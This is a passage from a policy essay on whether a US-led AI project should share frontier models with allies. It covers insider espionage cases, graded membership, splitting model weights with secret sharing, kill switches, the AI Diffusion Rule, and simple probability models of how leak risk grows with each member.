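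So the case is good evidence that an insider could take secrets from a leading developer, but not that the Chinese state arranged the theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. This isn't very reassuring, because even a disorganised thief copied files for about a year, and a professional with a government's help would presumably do better.

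In a newer case, federal prosecutors announced a charge on 13 October 2026 against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The complaint alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there, in meetings he had no authority to attend. OpenAI said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

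No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Alfozan's lawyer called it "wholly out of character" and told reporters that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. Still, a recorder in the right room could capture an algorithmic secret without anyone accessing a protected computer.

A background check might not have stopped either man. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while a Chinese company was courting him. Alfozan had been a lawful permanent resident since 2020. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article republished by Mint) that employers usually verify who people are and then trust what they do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but both cases fit his description. They suggest that a project should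 rely more on monitoring what its employees do than on where they come from.

The Alfozan case also gives the jurisdiction argument some support. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was installed, and the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after that. He had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing described in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). If someone had hidden the same device in an allied laboratory, American agents would have had to wait for the local police, and a suspect might have left in the meantime.

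### What exclusion gains if a rival is already inside

After a year of research and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris called every American frontier laboratory "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to its secrets. They think the party gained this access long ago and that other powers probably have access too. They argue that the United States has no lead to lose until the laboratories are secure.

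Harris and Harris draw part of their evidence from an earlier investigation, in which insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher recalled a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory. Outsiders cannot check anonymous statements like these, and the International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. Harris and Harris may well be right that China has sources in some laboratories. Their stronger claim, that the United States has no lead at all, is harder to reconcile with American models staying several months ahead, although China's shortage of chips could explain part of that gap.

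If they are right, building the model in America isn't enough. The new project would have to be far more secure than the laboratories its staff came from. Harris and Harris accept this, and propose a new data centre with security designed in from the start. But they also say that American data centres rely on Chinese components, which China could compromise for spying or sabotage, and on chips made in Taiwan. Moving that production home would take years, so even a project without foreign members would still contain a lot of foreign hardware.

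Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, warns that a single national project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Such a project would collect the best models and methods in one place, so a thief who got in could take all of them.

A national project would also have trouble staying secret. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, didn't appear on maps, and its staff could not communicate freely with outsiders. An AI project might need a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, and it would recruit from an industry where people often change jobs. If China already has sources in the laboratories, they would probably notice when colleagues began to leave for a government programme.

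A rival that found out about the work might sabotage it as well as steal it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state's bid for dominance through AI invites others to sabotage it. Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* that they advise the United States against a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI and propose deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. Some of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed described a similar scenario, in which China would copy what it needed from a laboratory close to superintelligence, quietly sabotage the laboratory's further work and finish developing superintelligence at home.

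This is a serious objection to a secret national project, but it gives little support to a broad one. A coalition of nine democracies that sought preponderance would also be bidding for dominance, and its rivals would have the same reason to sabotage it. Allies might make the coalition look less threatening, as Belfield hopes, but they would also make its plans harder to hide.

Turning away the ninth ally makes a secret safer only if a rival would have failed to get it in America but would have succeeded through that ally. If China already has a source who knows an American laboratory's training methods, a second source in the ninth country would tell it little new. Excluding the country would then mean giving up money, researchers and goodwill for a small gain in secrecy.

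A developer can guard model weights more easily than methods, so long as no second copy sits in a less secure country, and neither Ding nor Alfozan is known to have taken any weights. Refusing to place weights abroad therefore helps a good deal even if American laboratories leak methods, and a country refused weights can still be offered other kinds of membership.

Exclusion should also become more valuable as American security improves. If a laboratory can stop criminals but not the best intelligence services, sharing its weights with an ally whose security is mediocre adds only a modest risk, because China can probably steal them from the laboratory anyway. If the laboratory reached SL5, the ally would become the easiest target. So the case for a small circle is strongest for a well-protected project that the United States has not yet built. Even that project need not be limited to one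 country, because the argument excludes only states that could not guard the weights as well as the United States would by then.

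## The case for graded membership

An alliance could also admit many countries but trust only a few of them with its secrets. Under graded membership, members receive different amounts of access, information and votes. The ninth ally might get logins this year and test results once its ministry has secured its networks, but it would never get the model weights. Supporters can accept much of what the other two camps say, because chips, money and political support come from having many members, while the worst leaks depend on what each member holds.

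Graded membership works only if an alliance can separate what is useful to share from what is dangerous. This is much easier when the alliance shares access to its systems through logins than when it shares researchers.

### Three circles and two coalitions

In their December 2024 Hoover Institution paper, Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny propose three circles of cooperation. The smallest would study what hostile states and other attackers could do with the most advanced AI, and develop countermeasures. Its staff might have to build models designed to do terrible harm to learn how to recognise and stop such models. The United States and Britain would form the core, because their AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) were already testing unreleased models together. Other allies might join later, but Zelikow and colleagues think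 extending the circle to all the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex". Those five countries built their partnership to intercept signals, which is different work.

The second circle is for countries that produce AI or the hardware for it. The paper says that, outside China, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain, and suggests that they might form a suppliers' group. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that agreed to regulate AI at home, and might enforce the agreement through export controls. The authors think this is worth considering but don't endorse it. They would welcome China into a broader suppliers' group if China set up a safety institute.

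The largest circle would exchange scientific findings about AI risks. The example given is the panel behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which then included thirty countries, China among them.

China could therefore belong to two of the three circles. The circles group countries by the work they do together, so a state can belong to several, and membership of an outer circle doesn't guarantee admission to the core. But the paper is about defence and treats whether governments should build AGI as a separate question, so its circles don't settle who would hold a jointly built model.

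Aschenbrenner had gone further six months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. His inner coalition would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, and NATO or other core democratic allies. Its members would develop superintelligence together, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. His outer coalition would be open to non-democracies, which would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the inner coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

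Both plans have an inner group and an outer one, but the inner groups differ greatly in size. Zelikow and colleagues begin with two countries, while Aschenbrenner's inner coalition would have more than thirty if all of NATO joined. Someone who accepts graded membership therefore still has to decide how many states belong in the top grade, and the earlier arguments about leaks apply in full to that decision.

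### Hosted access and test results

Hosted access is the easiest benefit to grade, and it already exists. The operator can offer one member its best model and another an older one, and set different query limits for each. The operator keeps the weights, but distillation and misuse become harder to detect as the number of legitimate accounts grows.

Test results need more sorting before they are shared. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposes asking whether each piece of information could include a company's sensitive property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. The American and British institutes would share information with the network by default if both answers were no, withhold it if either were yes, and judge unclear cases individually.

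| Thurnherr's category | Examples | What the institutes would do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, test results for released models | Decide case by case |
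| "High trust" | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyberattacks on developers, weights, algorithmic secrets | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

The scheme protects the things a rival would most like to steal, but it makes test results poor compensation for countries that don't get the weights. An ally wants to hear about a dangerous capability before the model comes out, so that it can prepare. Results for an unreleased model are in the top category and drop to the middle one only after release, so the ninth ally would get its warning too late.

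A shorter warning might solve this. Officials could tell an ally that the next model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of industrial software, without explaining how they got it to do so. Thurnherr similarly suggests that the institutes might share reports of cyberattacks in less detail.

A leaked result could still steer a rival towards a line of research it had thought unpromising, and a leaked test method could help someone draw out a dangerous ability. An alliance would also need a version of the third-party rule, which would bar members from passing on a warning without the sender's consent. Members of the international network have already agreed to share findings and test results "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide what that means. Thurnherr's categories are a proposal, and she expects them to need frequent revision.

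### Weights in a guarded building abroad

Some allies will want the model to run on their own soil so that a fault in an undersea cable cannot cut them off, which means a copy of the weights has to be there too. *OpenAI for Countries* says that in such partnerships no person or organisation will gain access to OpenAI's models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval, and that OpenAI will continuously oversee everyone who has access. OpenAI also says it will assess the risk of each new model before deployment, because some advanced models may be unsuitable for some environments. A partner might therefore host this year's model but have to use next year's over a network.

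In return, partner countries commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's US data centre project. OpenAI also wants the world's most advanced AI infrastructure to stay in the United States, so here a company is running a graded arrangement.

The safeguards should make theft by local staff harder, and would keep the host government from getting a copy of the weights just by asking. They would do much less if that government sent police into the building. Encryption would protect machines that were switched off, provided the keys were elsewhere, but a running machine holds the weights in usable form. Zelikow and colleagues expect that only a few governments could take the precautions that very sensitive data centres need.

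OpenAI's document gives a policy for foreign deployments but names no country, site or security level, so it is not evidence that the weights of the company's best model are already stored abroad. Hosting those weights abroad is at least conceivable if RAND is right about SL5 facilities for finished models.

### Splitting the weights

Forethought's proposal would give founding members a part in guarding the model without giving any of them a usable copy. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the nine founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. Forethought doesn't choose a method for this. The simplest would probably be to leave the terabytes of weights in one encrypted file and split the key, which is tiny, using a technique called Shamir's secret sharing.

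1. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number. Without the key, the encrypted file is useless to a thief.
2. A computer picks a random curve that passes through the key's value at zero. The curve is a polynomial of degree five, a kind that any six points determine exactly. The computer gives each founder one other point on the curve as its share.
3. The project destroys the key and every unencrypted copy of the weights.
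4. When at least six founders agree to use the model, they send their shares to a secure machine. It reconstructs the curve, reads off the key and decrypts the weights.

Any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights, so any four can block the other five by withholding their shares. Five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some curve through their five points.

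This gives the United States less power than it might expect. It could not unlock the model alone, as intended, but it could not block the others alone either. Unlocking depends on the number of countries that agree, not their share of the votes, so six of its eight allies could unlock the weights against its wishes. They would break the treaty if they then deployed the model, because major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the allies cannot reach that without the American share.

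An American veto would be easy to add. The project could create 12 shares, give the United States four and each of the eight allies one, and require nine to unlock the file. The United States would then need five allies to open it, and the allies couldn't open it without the United States because they would hold only eight shares.

Forethought proposes splitting the weights to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, and relies on strong security to stop theft by outsiders. Splitting also helps against theft while the weights are in storage, since a thief needs both the encrypted file and six shares.

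Splitting the decryption key into shares helps much less when the model is running. Chips cannot do useful work with encrypted weights, so somebody has to join the shares and decrypt the weights wherever the model runs. A thief who gets into that data centre can look for the decrypted weights without needing any shares. Special hardware can reduce this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the processor, but the processor still has to work with them in decrypted form.

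Leak risk depends more on the number of sites where the weights are joined than on the number of shareholders. If nine countries hold shares and the model runs in one building, a thief has one place to attack for a usable copy, whereas if three countries hold shares and each runs the model at home, there are three. Forethought wants half of the project's computing power outside the United States, so its plan could create many such sites. Making a ninth ally a shareholder would add little risk compared with building it a data centre.

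Splitting also does not protect a model in training, because the weights change throughout and the developer's systems need them in usable form for months. Once six founders have unlocked a model, they cannot be sure that the host country will delete the unlocked copy when asked.

The mathematics of secret sharing is decades old, but using it to control a frontier model across nine governments is still a proposal, and Forethought would adopt it only "if technically feasible".

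### Kill switches

Forethought proposes adding kill switches to the data centres because the lock stops working as a safeguard once it is open. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to the switches, so the allies could shut down the data centres if the United States took them over after the project had created AGI.

The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could stop the project alone. If so, a single frightened government could do so, as could a spy who had stolen that government's codes. Requiring six leaders to agree would make sabotage harder, but they might take a day to reach a decision needed within an hour.

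A switch that foreign leaders can use also needs some connection to the data centre, which should have as few connections as possible. Engineers could limit the danger of theft by letting a stop signal in and nothing out. They could do less to guard against force, since a government with soldiers inside the data centre might disable the switch, or copy the weights to machines without one and run the model there.

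So a kill switch protects allies against a partner who hesitates or moves slowly, but does little against one who has prepared. Like split weights, it doesn't yet exist in the form Forethought wants. In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues wrote that work on building limits on misuse into AI hardware was still at a very early stage, and a switch shared by nine governments would be harder to build.

### An American attempt to grade the world

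In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US government tried to write grades of access into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the Commerce Department, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but it also expected large benefits from the same models if approved users worked with them under secure conditions. It therefore tried to control where chips and models went without banning all exports.

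The top grade, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It included all eight allies that Forethought later proposed as founders. Companies based in these places could generally import advanced chips without a licence. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would normally approve licences for most other countries until the country had used up its allocation of chips, and then refuse them. They would normally refuse any licence for a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

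BIS also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights. Companies headquartered in top-grade countries could receive these weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met the rule's security requirements. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* allowed the facility to be in a middle-grade country, though not in Macau or an embargoed state. BIS thus trusted the company that received the weights more than the country where they were stored. A hostile host government would still be a problem, because the rule asked operators for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but these probably could not stop an army.

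A facility that stored weights had to meet roughly the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and outside assessors had to certify this every year. BIS also required guards or intrusion sensors, and banned windows in the core server areas. Operators had to keep weights on devices that no other organisation used. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed state, and had to scrutinise people who had worked for companies based there. They also had to protect proprietary training techniques to the same level as weights.

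One requirement dealt with slow theft over a network. Operators had to cap the data that could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, operators could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

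These requirements were serious, but a standard for unclassified data is unlikely to meet SL5. The rule also let developers publish their weights, so it could protect only weights that their owners wanted to keep secret.

BIS also limited where companies could put their computing power. A top-grade company that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in top-grade countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies with these authorisations needed permission to train a controlled model outside the top grade, but they could still sell hosted access and rent out chips for running models. Overall, the rule allowed hosted access very widely, rationed chips, and restricted weights to trusted companies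 in guarded buildings.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule's requirements. They were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, with a January 2026 deadline for the security requirements for weights. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

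The department only began to rescind the rule. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the announcement was not a final action and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It was still there in August 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier explains that BIS does not enforce the rule. The government sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

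The episode shows that officials can turn grades into detailed legal conditions. Nobody had to store weights under those conditions, so the episode provides no evidence about whether they would have prevented a leak.

### Would the lower grades accept their place?

The Commerce Department's reasons for withdrawing the rule suggest that grading harms diplomatic relations. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top grade, so the rule divided a single market. Poland, a NATO member, was outside the top grade. So was Israel, although Zelikow and colleagues count it among the countries that dominate the hardware supply chain.

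Even countries in the top grade had reason to resent the rule. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American controls also covered the closed weights of advanced models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. A French company that trained such a model in France would still have had to follow American rules to send it to a customer in another country.

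A supporter of grading can reply that the Diffusion Rule was a poor imitation of an alliance, because Washington assigned the grades alone and gave the graded countries no vote. A negotiated treaty could publish the conditions for each grade, and states might accept a lower place more readily if they knew what would raise it. They might also accept it because the realistic alternative is nothing. These replies are reasonable, but a lower grade would still be an insult. Zelikow and colleagues think it unwise to copy nuclear arrangements that formally divide countries into "haves" and "have nots", which is a reason to describe the circles by their work and avoid ranking the members.

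Members in lower tiers will also press to move up. When the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, the law firm Steptoe said countries outside the "low-risk" group might be able to secure better access, and noted speculation that chip controls could enter trade talks. The rule itself had already offered a smaller step up, a larger allocation of chips for countries that gave Washington assurances. If countries can bargain for promotion, an alliance that starts with two core members may end up with twelve, including some admitted because they bought aircraft or lowered a tariff.

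Some of this pressure is useful, because a country that must protect its networks before it can receive test results has a good reason to do so. The danger is that countries such as the ninth ally, whose equipment the project needs, will be given exceptions. An alliance could make exceptions harder to grant by writing the security conditions into the treaty and letting outside inspectors decide who meets them, but inspectors cannot stop a president who badly wants a deal. Members of the F-35 programme accepted different levels of participation, so governments do sometimes sign up for less than full membership.

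The hardest objection is that a country without the weights depends on the goodwill of whoever has them. The operator can end hosted access overnight, as allies learned in June 2026. A hospital or an army that had built its work around the model would have to stop using it, and its government might conclude that it should have built its own model.

A treaty could promise notice before cutting access and forbid members to treat foreign users worse than domestic ones. The Diffusion Rule had a similar clause, which would have prohibited hosted access from data centres abroad only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing in the United States. Such a clause makes cutting access harder because a government must also inconvenience its own companies. But it is still a promise that a government can withdraw easily, and BIS needed only a press release to stop enforcing the whole rule.

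A firmer guarantee would need a copy of the weights that Washington could not withhold. With split weights, the alliance could store an encrypted copy in an allied data centre, with one share for each of nine founders, and six allies could unlock it if the United States cut them off. This works only if Washington cannot veto the unlocking. If it insists on a veto, the allies are back to relying on a promise. The copy would also have to run in a building outside the United States, where a thief could reach it. Graded membership therefore cannot fully guarantee that allies will never lose the model while keeping the weights in very few places.

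## How leak risk grows with each member

Supporters of a small coalition say that every extra member makes a leak more likely, and supporters of a broad one rarely deny it. Neither Forethought nor Belfield estimates how much more likely, and nobody has the data to do so. The probabilities and leak rates below are therefore illustrative, but they are still useful because some of the results hold for a wide range of inputs.

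Suppose each of n members holds a full copy of the model weights and has the same probability p of leaking it within a year, whatever happens to the others. One member keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 10 per cent for the United States alone, 27 per cent for three members and 61 per cent for nine (the United States and eight allies). A ninth ally would raise it to 65 per cent, an increase of about four percentage points, compared with nine for the first ally. The increase shrinks because a new member's leak changes the result only if nobody else leaks, which becomes less likely as the alliance grows.

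Good protection can matter more than a short membership list. If nine members each independently have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 8.6 per cent, which is lower than the risk from a single member with a 10 per cent chance.

Splitting the weights changes the result far more. If a thief needs six of nine shares, the chance of success is the sum of C(9, k) p^k (1 − p)^(9 − k) for k from six to nine, where p is each member's chance of losing its share and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. When p is 10 per cent, the thief's chance is about 0.006 per cent, or one in 16,000. At 30 per cent, it is 2.5 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if all nine held full copies.

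These figures hold only for weights in storage. Once the model runs in one building with a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the risk is back to 10 per cent. With three such buildings it is 27 per cent.

### How long until the first leak

A leak rate is easier to use than a yearly probability for estimating how long a secret is likely to last. It is the average number of leaks a member would have per year. If members leak independently and at constant rates, the coalition's total rate, λ, is the sum of the members' rates. The chance of getting through t years without a leak is then e^(−λt), and the mean time to the first leak is 1/λ years.

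Suppose each ally has a rate of 0.05 leaks a year, or one every 20 years. The American project may well have a higher rate, since it also trains the model and so has more people close to its secrets.

| Leak rate of the American project, per year | Mean time to first leak with no allies | With one ally | With eight allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 240 months | 120 months | 27 months |
| 0.3 | 40 months | 34 months | 17 months |
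| 1.0 | 12 months | 11.4 months | 8.6 months |

If the American project averages 0.3 leaks a year, adding eight allies cuts the mean time to a leak from 40 months to 17 and raises the chance of a leak in the first year from 26 to 50 per cent. If it averages one leak a year, the same eight allies shorten the mean time by only about three and a half months. These figures support the earlier argument that keeping allies out matters most when the core is otherwise secure. If the United States spent heavily to bring its own rate down to 0.05, the mean time to a leak would be 20 years alone, but little more than two years with eight allies holding copies.

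### What an ally must bring

The added leak risk from allies can also be measured in months of lost lead. Suppose the coalition has a six-month lead and any leak erases all of it. The expected lead after a year is then 6 × e^(−λ) months. With an American rate of 0.3, that is 4.4 months without allies, 4.2 with one ally and 3.0 with eight. One ally reduces the expected lead by about a week, and eight reduce it by about a month and a half.

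On this count alone, an ally is worth admitting if it adds more expected lead than it takes away. Let L be the lead without the ally, g the time the ally would add, μ the ally's leak rate and T the number of years considered. The coalition gains by admitting the ally if

(L + g) × e^(−(λ + μ)T) > L × e^(−λT)

which simplifies to

g > L × (e^(μT) − 1)

With a six-month lead and a one-year horizon, the ally has to add at least nine days to the lead. That is more than the week its membership takes away, because there is about a 30 per cent chance that a leak will wipe out the added days too. As a rule of thumb, an ally with a leak rate of 0.05 must lengthen the lead by about 5 per cent for every year considered.

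This condition doesn't depend on the American leak rate, λ. When American security is poor, adding an ally does less additional harm, but the lead that ally adds is also more likely to be lost. These effects cancel, so poor American security isn't by itself a reason to give allies copies. It becomes one if the ally's contribution would survive a leak, as a refusal to sell chip-making machines to China would. Such a contribution has to be worth only a week if the American leak rate is 0.3, and about three days if it is 1.0.

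If better algorithms keep halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, nine days of progress is worth about 2.7 per cent more computing power. Applied to the American stock of October 2025, that is roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The other six G7 countries then had about 13,000 each on average, so a typical one could not have justified receiving a full copy of the weights with its chips alone. If hosted access carried a tenth of the risk, the same country would need to contribute only about 2,800 chips, far fewer than it had.

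Some of these assumptions overstate the harm of adding allies. A stolen model goes out of date, so a leak early in the year might erase only part of the coalition's lead by the end of the year. If it erased half, the expected loss from adding each ally would also be halved. An ally's intelligence service might also catch spies in American laboratories. If that lowered the American leak rate from 0.3 to 0.25, it would offset the risk of giving the ally its own copy.

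Other assumptions in this estimate also favor admitting the ally. If the leak risk is counted over two years instead of one, the ally would have to add 19 days to the coalition's lead to justify receiving a copy. The ally would also have to add more time if the lead were longer, because a leak would then destroy more of it. With the 24-month lead that the coalition's supporters hope for, the ally would have to add more than five weeks.

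### How long the lead is

Published measurements of the present gap range from three to seven months, depending on what they compare. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

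Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models about three months behind in October 2025. The gaps it lists for particular skills in 2026 are longer, at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

These figures are a useful check on the assumed six months, but they compare open models with closed ones, while the lead as defined here is between the United States and China. The two comparisons overlap because several of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also have closed models and, presumably, unreleased ones. American companies have unreleased models too, so the gap between the two countries could be longer or shorter than these figures.

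The figures also measure only past gaps. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the model scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, which puts Kimi about five months behind. Moonshot might need longer than that to match the best American model of April if it ran short of chips. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from about 148 to 159. If the other models' scores were exact, Kimi could be anywhere from level with GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, to more than eight months behind.

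The measured gap also reflects any help that rivals have already had from distillation or theft. Without that help they might be further behind, so the lead without a leak may be longer than the measured gap.

The result doesn't depend much on whether the lead is four months or seven. An ally with a leak rate of 0.05 must add about six days with a four-month lead and about 11 with a seven-month lead. Doubling the ally's leak rate would roughly double the required days, and we know far less about leak rates than about the lead.

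A model that follows several months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the open model that led its cyber comparison, built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped.

### When members differ

The calculations so far assume that every ally has the same risk, which would not be true of a real alliance. Suppose eight of nine members each have a 5 per cent chance of leaking a full copy within a year and the ninth has a 50 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak rises from 61 to 67 per cent. Expelling the careless member would lower that chance to 34 per cent, while expelling one of the careful members would lower it only to 65 per cent. An alliance can therefore reduce its risk more by being strict about whom it admits than by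 setting a low limit on the number of members.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defines a "weakest-link" good as one where the amount the whole community enjoys equals the smallest amount any member contributes. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer systems and explains it with a city wall. The builders face a weakest-link problem if the wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point, a total-effort problem if its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work, and a best-shot problem if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

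Guarding copies of a model's weights is close to a weakest-link problem, in which security depends on the least secure member. Finding a better training method is closer to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's success can serve every member. Paying for a data centre depends on members' combined contributions. An ally that contributes a lot of money may therefore still increase the risk of a leak.

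Varian also explains why a member might choose to be the weak link. Each member gains a value v if the system works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. It adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the extra safety is worth to it, and it gains nothing by exceeding the effort of the laxest member. The member with the lowest ratio of value to cost therefore sets the level of effort for all.

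This is awkward for Forethought's plan, in which the eight smaller founders would own less than 2 per cent each on average, against 52 per cent for the United States. If a country cared about theft only in proportion to its ownership, an ally would have less than a twenty-seventh of the American incentive to prevent it. Allies also care about their own safety and good relations with Washington, so the real difference is surely smaller. But Forethought's draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, and a small shareholder has little financial reason to pay for that much security.

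The effect of adding members depends on how similar they are. In Varian's model, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as members with different costs join, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom security is very expensive. Adding identical members makes no difference. The earlier calculation found that nine identical members were far more likely to leak than one because it treats each copy as a separate risk, whereas in Varian's model the whole system holds or fails together, depending on the member who makes the least effort. Treating the risks as separate seems more accurate for several copies in several countries, but Varian's point about incentives applies either way.

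A rich member can gain by paying for a poor member's guards and secure hardware. In Varian's model, the level of security members choose depends on the highest cost of effort among them, while the level best for everyone depends on the average cost. The United States might therefore get more safety from a dollar spent in the weakest ally's data centre than from another dollar spent at home.

The order in which members act also matters. If they all choose at once, they can get stuck at a low level of effort because each expects little of the others. If they choose in turn and can see what others have done, they settle on the highest level that the least committed member will accept. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which participants contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, they shirked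 least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones. This is mildly encouraging for an alliance that inspects its members and shares the findings among them. But a ministry can hide a good deal from an inspector, so members would know less about each other's efforts than the participants, who could see what everyone had contributed.

Varian's legal remedy is a standard of care. If the system fails, any member that fell below the standard pays the others for the damage, while members that met it pay nothing. In the model, this leads everyone to make the right amount of effort. An alliance could copy the standard more easily than the penalty, because no ally could compensate the others for a lost lead in AI, and members might not discover a leak until much later. The alliance would do better to inspect members in advance and take away access from those that fall short.

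### Common suppliers and chosen targets

One breach may also expose several members at once. If nine data centres use the same chips, security software or staff-vetting contractor, a spy who gets into that supplier could reach all nine.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that this happens within a year, and that each member's own failings raise its total risk to 10 per cent, as before. If every member holds a full copy, the chance of at least one leak falls from 61 to 42 per cent, because members now tend to fail at the same time and a thief gains nothing from a second copy. If the members instead hold shares of split weights, the chance that a thief gets enough shares rises from 0.006 per cent to 5 per cent, which is nearly 800 times as high.

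The low estimate of leak risk for split weights depends almost entirely on the members failing independently. Founders who adopted such a scheme should therefore store their shares on different hardware, with software from different companies. That would be inconvenient and would conflict with allies' usual wish to buy compatible equipment.

The coalition also gains less from keeping out a country that shares suppliers with the United States, because American laboratories are already exposed to any flaw in the products they use.

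The calculations also treat leaks as random accidents, but spies choose their targets. If China had only a few teams able to steal weights, it would send them to the member with the weakest security. In the alliance with eight careful members and one careless one, the chance of a leak would then be about 50 per cent, the careless member's own risk, instead of 67 per cent. Another careful ally would add almost no risk, because spies would not bother to attack it.

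Expelling the careless member would help less than it seems. The teams would turn to the remaining eight, whose risk might have been only 5 per cent partly because an easier target was available. China's intelligence services are also large and could presumably attack several members at once.

A small ally may not be able to make an attacker give up. In Varian's simplest case, with one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the ratio of its cost of effort to its potential gain is higher than the ratio of the defender's cost of effort to its potential loss. Otherwise, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to do everything it can. China might value a frontier model far more than an ally with a small share in it would value keeping it secret, so the ally could guard its copy as well as its own interests justified and still face constant attacks.

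### An estimate from exposed secrets

A rate estimated from real secrets would be more useful than the invented ones. Grimes (2016) estimated one in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to find out whether the many people supposedly needed to fake the Moon landings or hide a cure for cancer could have kept quiet.

His formula resembles the one for nine members, with people in place of countries. If each of N people has a probability p of exposing a secret in a year, by accident or on purpose, the yearly rate of exposure is

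φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt). To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

| Secret | People, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
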